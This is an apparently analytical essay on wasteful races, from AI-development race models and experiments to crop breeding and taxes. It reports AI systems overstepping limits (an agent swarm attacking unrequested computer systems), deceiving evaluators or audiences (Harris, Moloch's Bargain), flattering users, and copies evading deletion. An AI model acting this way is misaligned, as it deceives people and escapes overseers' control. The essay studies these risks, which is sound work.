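| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they are probably closer to the last column than to the first.

Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. When capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five.

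The results depend heavily on enmity, which in the model compares losing the race with suffering a disaster. Enmity therefore depends partly on who the disaster would harm. A value of 1 may seem absurd for companies whose staff would rather see a rival succeed than live through a catastrophe, but it would fit a company that would go bankrupt in either case and cared about nothing else. If the company's leaders expected to die in the disaster, its enmity would be much lower. Competitors therefore behave as though they hated each other when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders. Even low enmity leaves some danger when the leading teams are close. With *e* at 0.1 and five teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 22 per cent.

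### When racing pays and when it doesn't

Armstrong and colleagues describe one race with one winner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds income during the race and a population of 100 virtual developers, who are more likely to imitate those with higher payoffs. A safe team needs *W* rounds to win the prize, while an unsafe team works *s* times as fast and needs only *W*/*s*. The unsafe team also spends nothing on precautions, but with some probability it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

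In a short race, the final prize is so large that other income hardly matters. Suppose the prize is 100 and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, so a prize won sooner counts for more. Over the time a safe race takes, two safe teams average 50 each. Without setbacks, two unsafe teams would average 75 each, and an unsafe team facing a safe one would get 150 while the safe team got nothing. Allowing for setbacks gives these average payoffs.

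| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, the teams are better off if both are unsafe, because the prize comes sooner and they usually keep it. At 60 per cent, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each team gains by being unsafe although they would both be better off if both were safe.

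When the risk from being unsafe is 70 per cent, a team does better to be safe if it knows its rival is safe. But if its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, its average payoff is about 34 if it is unsafe and 25 if it is safe. Since teams in the model sometimes change strategy by mistake, the population is unsafe most of the time. When the risk is 90 per cent, being unsafe is so dangerous that safe behaviour spreads.

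The race is therefore wasteful for the racers when the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33 and 78 per cent here. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that rules that enforce safety help in this range but would do harm when the risk is lower.

A long race gives a different result, because the final prize is too distant to matter and teams depend on what they earn each round. With the values Han and colleagues use, and without inspections, two safe teams earn 1 unit each per round, while two unsafe teams earn 2 each before allowing for the risk. Both teams would therefore do better unsafe if the risk was below 50 per cent. But teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move have the advantage over unsafe teams once the risk exceeds 25 per cent.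 Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging more risk-taking when the risk is between 25 and 50 per cent.

That could be good advice for companies that would lose only their own money, but terrible advice if a setback meant a disaster for the public, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the racers' average payoff. In the short race with a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe teams together gain 20 units more than two safe ones. If each setback also did outsiders harm worth more than a third of the prize, the harm would outweigh that gain without changing how the teams behave.

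In one version of Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe team's setback also destroys some or all of its safe rival's earnings. In a short race this changes little, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. In a long race, this harm makes unsafe behaviour more common. If the safe rival loses everything, the risk at which the copying teams gain the advantage rises from 25 to 50 per cent, because being careful no longer protects a team from its rival's carelessness.

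### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar contest. Participants recruited online were paired as rival companies, and in each round both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A Safe choice earned 1 unit of experimental money against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

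The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser kept the smaller earnings from each round and faced no setback.

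A nine-round race, the expected length, shows the temptation to choose Unsafe. The table gives a player's average earnings if both players always choose Safe, if both always choose Unsafe, and if the player chooses Unsafe only once against a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
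| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead and wins the whole prize at little risk. As with trees, a slight lead is enough. But the rival can also choose Unsafe, and at the two higher risks both players lose heavily if they keep escalating.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people's willingness to gamble in a separate task would affect how often they chose Unsafe, and found no such effect. They then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. People responded to risk, but only weakly considering how much was at stake.

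Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe response by about 2.4, which would raise a 45 per cent chance to 66 per cent. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

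Some of the link with the rival's move may arise because some pairs take more risks overall. In an analysis that adjusted for this, the link was less than half as strong as in the comparable analysis that didn't, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The adjusted analysis may understate the effect, because two players who keep provoking each other also take more risks as a pair.

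The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker. In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Being behind predicted Unsafe choices only in the most complex analysis, where the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival showed the opposite tendency. Since each Unsafe choice also moves a player ahead, the effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the effect of the habits that produced it.

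The experiment had no group working alone for the same money, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. But it does show that people in a race will take large risks with their own earnings, even when both players would do better if they both held back.

### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game. The models' choices varied widely, which suggests that the rules of a race do not by themselves determine behaviour. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent, with the other five models in between. People chose it 56 per cent of the time.

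The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, which is close to the best strategy if both players behave alike. The rival's last move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. It hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano, for which the best predictor was the gap between the players.

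Instructions could outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues found that describing the company's executive as very willing to gamble, rather than very cautious, changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The payoffs stayed the same, so a race's incentives alone don't determine how a competitor behaves, at least when the competitor is a language model following a prompt.

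The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not give that test to the seven main models, which may have done better.

An unsafe winner, whether a person or a language model, could lose its own earnings but could not harm its rival or anyone outside the game. People therefore had a selfish reason for caution that an AI developer would lack wherever the damage fell on others. But people might also take more care when a stranger could be hurt, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would be more or less cautious in that case. Another experiment could test this by adding to each pair a third participant who makes no choices and loses money when an unsafe winner has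 a setback. If the players chose Unsafe as often as players whose setbacks cost nobody anything, they would be behaving like the trees in the bystander game.

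## Whether AI systems race against each other

The racers in the previous section were companies, played in the experiments by people or language models. AI systems themselves may also compete, because developers copy some models and abandon others, and users choose between the models' answers. If this amounts to natural selection, AI systems could acquire traits that help them spread, whether or not anyone wants those traits.

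### Does selection act on AI systems?

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some variants spread more than others, even if no genes are involved. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Models vary because companies adapt them to different tasks. New models resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs and data. Companies also imitate whatever succeeds, as Microsoft did when it replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

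Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better, and the companies that use it will outcompete others. An AI could also spread by appearing useful without being useful.

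In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the three conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are docile because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which domesticated animals breed, while feral animals choose for themselves. By this test AI systems are still domesticated, since GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making more copies of itself than other models did. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because people also breed fighting dogs and could develop AI for war.

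AI development also differs from typical biological evolution in that engineers make large, planned changes and companies borrow ideas from their competitors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds that AI systems can pass on improvements they have learned and can themselves decide where to search for new ones. These differences can make evolution faster and less blind, but the people or systems doing the selecting still determine which traits spread through what they reward.

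Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied that breeders of AI aren't free to choose, because a company that selects a safer but less competitive model may lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But airline passengers risk dying in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. Aviation is therefore a good guide to AI failures that hurt the customer. Where the harm falls on outsiders, customers have less reason to demand safety, and the comparison depends on regulation, which Boudry and Friederich also credit for making these industries safer.

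### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that can evolve. According to Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control. They think even the breeder scenario is dangerous.

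According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, their reason is that farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make them better at deceiving people. As in the stalk-eyed flies, selection on one trait can alter another that is inherited with it. But the link between an AI's ability and its controllability could differ between training methods.

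Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also selected on outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but a hidden flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, unlike a flaw in a single dog.

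Boudry also argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This may be true of a model that has finished training. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training itself as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Training adjusts a model to do better on some objective. If the people scoring its answers fail to detect a deceptive one and give it a high score, training makes such answers more common. This can happen without the model having a motive to deceive, just as orchids can trick insects without one.

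*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) develops a version of this argument for AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and this allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness doesn't have to rise over time. It falls, for example, if each program designs only one successor and that successor is always less fit than its parent. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors that keep copying its design, the population ends up at the highest fitness that any reachable program has.

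Programs win when their descendants do well over many generations. Suppose one line alternately doubles and halves each generation, while another grows by 10 per cent every generation. After ten generations, the first is back where it started, and the second is 2.6 times its starting size.

Harris shows that selection increases both real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators if fitness is the sum of the two. This weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies, that an AI must already be selfish before it would deceive its breeders. In Harris's model, deception spreads because it brings more computing power, whatever first caused it. Harris suggests allocating that power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. Boudry and Friederich also say that deception could grow gradually only if designers missed it or failed to select against it generation after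 generation. Harris's model doesn't test this, because its programs can't adapt to what people do.

In the ecosystem scenario, people try to delete AI systems that copy themselves. Müller and colleagues argued in April that unless such control is perfect, it selects most strongly for traits that enable escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten of a million copies can evade deletion and pass this ability on. If people delete 99 per cent of the others, evaders make up 0.1 per cent of the survivors, but if people delete 99.99 per cent, evaders make up 9 per cent. Stricter control is still worth having because it leaves about 110 copies instead of about 10,000, though the remaining copies are harder to remove.

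Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability. For selection to begin, the copies would also need heritable differences that affect how many further copies they make. Boudry agrees that AI systems evolving in the wild would be dangerous, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he and Müller's group disagree about how near that danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem without a way to measure when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

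### Programs that evolve against each other

Researchers have evolved AI-written programs against each other in a closed environment. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The aim is to crash the other warriors and be the last one running. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and the researchers kept those that did best. They also kept a collection of warriors that behaved differently from each other, because the search worked worse without one.

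They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of those 294, 283 (96 per cent) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior matched or beat only 27.9 per cent of them, because each had specialised against the opponent it evolved to fight. Evolution still helped a great deal, since a warrior that the language model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 per cent on average.

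In the second experiment, the opposition kept changing. For each of 96 human-written warriors, the researchers evolved a warrior to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. They tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. The share of these that a winner could match or beat rose over the rounds, and one evolved warrior reached 85 per cent.

Evolving against a single opponent can therefore produce skills that are of little use against others, as with the parasites and hosts in an earlier section, while a growing range of opponents favours more general skill. In most races, biologists can compare rivals only with each other. The human-written warriors took no part in this contest, so they served as a fixed standard, and the improvement against them was more than relative.

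As the rounds went on, winners from the 96 runs also had increasingly similar results against the human-written warriors, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in mammals and insects. The tendency was weak and appeared only when they combined results from many runs.

Facing many earlier winners also reduced the number of cycles in which one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. The researchers often found such cycles when each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, and found 77 per cent fewer when it faced up to ten earlier winners. But the earlier winners never changed in response. If they had, the new warriors might have had to keep changing without becoming more general, as the hosts and parasites of the Red Queen do.

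The experiment can't show whether the race left the warriors better or worse off. At each moment, the warriors still running share a fixed amount of fitness. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5. If neither crashes, both get 1. The total is 2 either way, so escalation can't reduce it. A more elaborate warrior also doesn't use up resources it could have used for something else, as a taller tree does. The simulated computer has no bystanders, so the experiment can't show how a race affects them either.

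### Winning sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a contest that affects bystanders. Two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In one form of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

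They compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories. Another language model judged whether each message misrepresented a product or contained disinformation. A manual check of 100 judgements, which also covered populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, agreed with 88 of them. The table gives the results for the models that learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

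| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

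Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The change was largest for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation almost tripled. The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales paired with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, come from two different ways of training Llama. The 14 per cent rise was from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of messages, or about three more deceptive messages in a thousand. The judge scored the messages three times, and in two of those rounds the rate was exactly the same before and after training.

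Deception and success didn't always increase together. Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more. When El and Zou repeated the study with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, populist language and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from the extra training alone.

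The gains extended beyond simulated buyers to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted.

These gains are positional, so if two people competing for attention both use the trained Qwen model, each goes back to winning half of the contests. But their readers see almost three times as much disinformation as before. This race is wasteful, and most of the harm falls on people other than the competitors. Neither competitor can quit alone without losing readers to the other. El and Zou didn't run that contest, since their models improved against fixed versions of themselves. If two models kept adapting to each other, they might produce more disinformation, or one might win readers back by exposing the other's false claims.

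### Is training on user approval a runaway?

AI companies can also train a model on whether users approve of its answers. If users approve of flattery, the model may learn to flatter them. This flattery resembles a peacock's train, which grew because peahens liked it. But in Fisher's process, the preference also strengthens as the ornament grows. The audience in El and Zou's experiment had the same tastes throughout, so the experiment could not show a runaway in this sense.

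A simple model shows how much depends on whether taste changes. Suppose that users have a favourite level of flattery, one unit above what the model now gives them. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap. Suppose too that users get used to flattery, so that each extra unit from the model raises their favourite level by *b* units. The gap is then multiplied in each round by

1 − (1 − *b*)/10,

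and, if *b* is less than 1, flattery rises in total by

1/(1 − *b*).

If taste never changes, *b* is zero and flattery rises by 1 unit and stops. It rises by 2 units if *b* is 0.5 and by 10 if *b* is 0.9. If *b* is above 1, the gap between the model's flattery and the level users favour grows every round. This is the same condition as in Lande's model, where a runaway needs the preference to change fast enough relative to the tail. If flattery also makes answers less accurate and users dislike that, *b* has to be further above 1 for a runaway to happen.

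Flattery could also increase a lot without any change in users' taste. In the model above, users have a favourite level of flattery, but they might instead always prefer the more flattering of two answers, like females with open-ended preferences for long tails. Flattery would then keep rising until the approval gained from a little more of it was cancelled by the approval lost through inaccuracy. The rise wouldn't accelerate as in a true runaway, but users could end up with very poor answers. An increase in a model's flattery is therefore not evidence of a runaway.

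Users' tastes could change in at least two ways. People may get used to praise and come to expect it. Or people who dislike flattery may leave, so that more of the remaining ratings come from people who enjoy it. If half the users like flattery, and a more flattering model drives away a fifth of those who don't, the share who like it rises from 50 to 56 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. This second process ends once everyone who dislikes flattery has left.

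*The sterile society* argues that AI tools continuously update their own criteria for success from users' behaviour, and that each round's output becomes the next round's input, so what people see and read becomes increasingly alike. El and Zou suggest that models that learn to write what people prefer could gain influence over those preferences. These arguments describe how taste and trait could evolve together, but they don't measure *b*. An experiment could measure it by randomly assigning people either a more flattering or a less flattering assistant for several months, then asking both groups to rate the same answers.

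A closer parallel to Fisher's process could arise if AI systems did the choosing too. El and Zou expect that people may let AI assistants shop for them, so that one model writes the sales pitch and another decides whether to buy. They also note that a model may favour writing in its own style. If developers built the buyer and the seller from the same parent model, the seller could inherit a writing style and the buyer a preference for it. That would resemble the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. Shoppers would have a reason to break the link, though, because an assistant that bought bad products would cost them money, and Fisher's process is fragile when choosing badly harms the chooser.

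### Attackers and defenders in computer security

Computer security is a better example of the Red Queen than of Fisher's process, because attackers and defenders want opposite things. Kumar and colleagues describe a current arms race in which malicious hackers use language models and defenders can use similar methods to find weaknesses in their own systems before releasing them. The competitors are people using AI, not AI systems that reproduce, but each side's progress still makes the other's earlier work less useful.

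If AI mainly reduces the resources needed for familiar kinds of attack, it may not give attackers any new adaptation that defenders can't counter. But that reduction can still make a race worse. In the two-tree game, when growing a trunk took fewer resources, both trees ended up worse off because each grew taller.

When attacks take a lot of money or effort, a company may be safe if it is better protected than its neighbours. If they take little enough of either that attackers can try every company at once, security becomes less of a positional trait, meaning that its value depends less on how a company compares with its neighbours.

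More attacks also give defenders a stronger reason to improve. A company that hackers rarely target gains little from fixing its software quickly, just as a bird that rarely meets cuckoos gains little from defending against them. Repairing a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it, so it is an absolute improvement as well as a move in the race.

Defenders can also cause damage by trying to keep up with attackers. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to help its software detect new methods of attack. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

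Boudry notes that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. Counting attacks can't show which side is gaining, because a rise may mean only that more people are attacking. Researchers could adapt biologists' time-shift experiments by testing archived attack tools against older, contemporary and newer versions of the same software on isolated machines. If attackers and defenders were keeping pace, tools from each year would succeed about equally often against software from that year, while newer software would withstand older tools better. Even then, attacks and faulty updates would harm people who depend on the software.

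## What has stopped wasteful races

Attackers and defenders in computer security keep escalating because whichever side stops first loses. Other wasteful races have the same problem, yet some have slowed or ended. Trees stop growing taller because each has to supply the energy for its own trunk. Some fish have lost their ornaments, probably because the ornaments no longer brought enough matings to outweigh their drawbacks. People have also stopped races on purpose, by breeding crops and hens for the group's output or by making rules for each other. In 2026 the leading AI developers began discussing a rule for themselves.

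### Fish that lost their swords

Many male swordtails, small freshwater fish of the genus *Xiphophorus*, grow a long extension of the tail fin called a sword. Females of most species prefer males with swords, but swords attract predators and slow the males' swimming. Preising, Gunn and colleagues compared the genomes of 24 species to work out how they are related, and concluded that swords have disappeared four times (*Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament*, 2024).

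Males of *X. continens* are small and have no sword, although their closest relative, *X. montezumae*, has the longest sword in the genus. Preising and colleagues found little sign that *X. continens* lost its sword by interbreeding with other swordless fish. Chance is an unlikely explanation for *X. pygmaeus*, another swordless species, because its genomes suggest that its population was once large, and chance eliminates traits more easily in small populations. The researchers think it more likely that ornaments became more of a burden or brought fewer matings. Both species may live in faster water than their relatives, where a sword would be a greater hindrance, but the evidence is anecdotal.

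A change in female taste probably explains the loss of the sword in a third species, *X. birchmanni*. It doesn't clearly explain the loss in *X. pygmaeus*, whose females still prefer ornamented males of other species to the plain males of their own. But males of *X. pygmaeus* and *X. continens* force females to mate instead of courting them, so they have little use for a sword.

Kirkpatrick's two-gene model shows how coercion could eliminate an ornament. In the earlier example, every male ends up with the ornament if half the females are choosy. But if males force four fifths of all matings, the choosy females control only 10 per cent of matings, less than the 12.5 per cent that even a rare ornament needs to persist. The ornament then disappears, even though female preferences stay the same.

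If that is what happened, the males replaced one contest with another that may be worse for females. Comparing living species can't show whether coercion caused the loss of the sword or followed it.

### Breeding for the group

A wheat plant that shades its neighbours may produce more seed than they do, but a farmer wants the largest harvest from the whole field. Plant breeders can therefore select against competitiveness even though natural selection favours it.

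Breeders first reduced competition among crop plants largely by accident. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* (Vain, Semchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that breeders in the 1960s shortened cereals mainly to stop heavily fertilised plants from falling over. The dwarf varieties also competed less for light.

Biernaskie, Garzón-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the genetic basis of competitiveness and the potential for cooperation*, separated the effect of height from other differences between varieties. They grew thale cress, a small weed, in tall and dwarf versions that differed in a single gene. When grown alone, tall and dwarf plants produced similar numbers of seed pods. But when four plants of the same version shared a pot, the dwarf groups averaged 23.5 more pods than the tall groups. Competitiveness also varied widely among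 hundreds of other lines without the dwarfing gene, so breeders may be able to reduce it in ways other than shortening plants.

The most dramatic results come from hens. Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and a breeder who picks the best layers may be picking the most aggressive birds. The geneticist William Muir instead kept each family in its own cage and bred from the families that did best as a group. In 1996 he reported that yearly deaths had fallen from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent within a few generations, while yearly egg production had risen from 91 to 237 per hen. The hens had also become less aggressive. Their lives improved along with their output, though selecting for a group's yield doesn't guarantee that.

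Vain and colleagues tried the same method on oats and barley. Each season they sowed ten plots of each crop (later eight), planting about a third more densely than farmers usually do. They sowed the next generation with seed from whichever plot had produced the most protein. To save time, they grew one generation in a field each summer and one in a greenhouse each winter, for eight generations in all.

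Field yields of grain and protein rose above those of the first summer generation in both oats and barley. Generation and rainfall together accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in protein yield in oats and 74 per cent in barley. But the gains slowed, and yields may have levelled off or begun to fall by the end. Plots also became more alike, particularly in barley, which would have left less variation to select from. Barley improved relative to three commercial varieties grown nearby in the same years, but oats showed no clear gain over the commercial oats used for comparison.

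The plants also put less of their growth into roots, as expected if they had earlier been growing extra roots to take nutrients from each other. But plants may need fewer roots on fertilised soil anyway. The plants grew taller rather than shorter, though they had more straw for their height and so were sturdier. The evidence for weaker competition is therefore better for roots than for stems.

Vain and colleagues accept that they can't be sure group selection caused the gains. They had no comparison lines grown from the same seed without group selection, so chance genetic change or the extra vigour of hybrids could have contributed. They also sowed the commercial varieties less densely than the experimental plots. Yields in the greenhouse fell over the same generations, so the improvement may have depended on conditions in the field.

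The payoff table from the first section shows why selection among mixed plots can be slow. Suppose that escalators make up half of the plants on average and 40 per cent in the best plot. That plot yields 3.6 offspring per plant and an average plot yields 3.5, a difference that better soil could hide. Even in the best plot, each escalator leaves one more offspring than a restrained plant does, so escalators make up 47 per cent of the seed for the next sowing, which undoes two thirds of the reduction gained by choosing that plot.

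If each plot instead held only one type, restrained plots would yield 4 per plant and escalating plots 3, and one round of selection would eliminate the escalating type. For this reason, Vain and colleagues recommend starting with plots of close relatives. Muir's cages already held close relatives.

Some competitive habits appear only when a plant detects neighbours, and breeders may miss them. In *Shade Avoidance Restricts Soybean Breeding Progress and Increases Herbivore Susceptibility*, Vonmetz, Kopp and colleagues (2026) grew 21 Canadian soybean varieties, released between 1922 and 2018, in separate pots. They placed green plastic beneath half of the plants. The plastic reflected light like that from neighbouring leaves but didn't reduce the light available for growth. Plants over the plastic grew taller, as they would to escape real neighbours. Newer varieties produced more seed than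 older ones, but the improvement was smaller over the plastic.

The difference was only just statistically significant, but it has a plausible cause. Breeders often start by selecting individual plants and compare whole plots only later. In a crowded field, this first step favours the plants that take the most from their neighbours.

### Taxes and caps

A breeder can stop a wasteful race among crops or hens by choosing which of them reproduce, but competing people usually have to make a rule that binds all of them. In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), the economist Robert Frank compares these people to bull elk. Large antlers help a bull defeat his rivals but make it harder to escape wolves among trees. If all antlers were half as large, the same bulls would win and all of them would be safer. Elk can't arrange this, but people can tax or limit the things they use to outdo each other.

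Frank is mainly concerned with spending, such as buying a larger house because other people's houses have become larger. He would replace income tax with a tax on what a household spends, at rates that rise steeply with the amount. He generally prefers taxes to bans, because a tax still lets the people who value something most have it.

In the two-tree game, a tax of 3 units on each metre of height would make both trees stop at 4 metres instead of 10. Each would use 4 units to grow its trunk and lose 12 to the tax. If each tree's tax went to the other tree, both would keep 46 units instead of 25. Wood that took more energy to grow would also make the trees shorter, but the extra energy would be lost.

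The standard reply to Frank is that such contests also create value. Companies that compete to be first produce inventions, and people who work harder to afford a better house do useful work for others. If each metre of height in the game gives outsiders *g* units, the best tax is 5 − *g* units per metre. When *g* is 2, a tax of 3 raises the total for trees and outsiders from 90 to 108 units. When *g* is 8, the same tax lowers the total from 210 to 156, and the trees should receive a subsidy instead. Frank answers that governments have to tax something, and that most already tax work and saving, which are useful. That is a good argument for taxing positional spending first, but it doesn't show how positional any kind of spending is.

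STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a cap of five submissions per author for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each extra paper gives its author another chance of acceptance, but reviewers have to read all of them.

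The cap hasn't kept the total down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as at earlier meetings. Someone who would once have sent two papers can still send five, and the rule doesn't limit the number of authors. The total might have been higher without the cap. The committee also publishes submissions under their authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work, so a paper that nobody understands may now embarrass the person who sends it.

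A group of theory faculty has proposed limiting the reward instead. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), they want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth paper from that period would then not improve a candidate's chances of a job. Nobody would have to count or police submissions, but the rule works only if most committees follow it.

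### What AI developers promised in 2026

AI developers have no equivalent of a breeder, though a government could play part of that role. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US for a way to pace AI in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

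The letter warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. It also said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had greatly accelerated progress since the summer, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then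 seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the limits on pace would need coordination.

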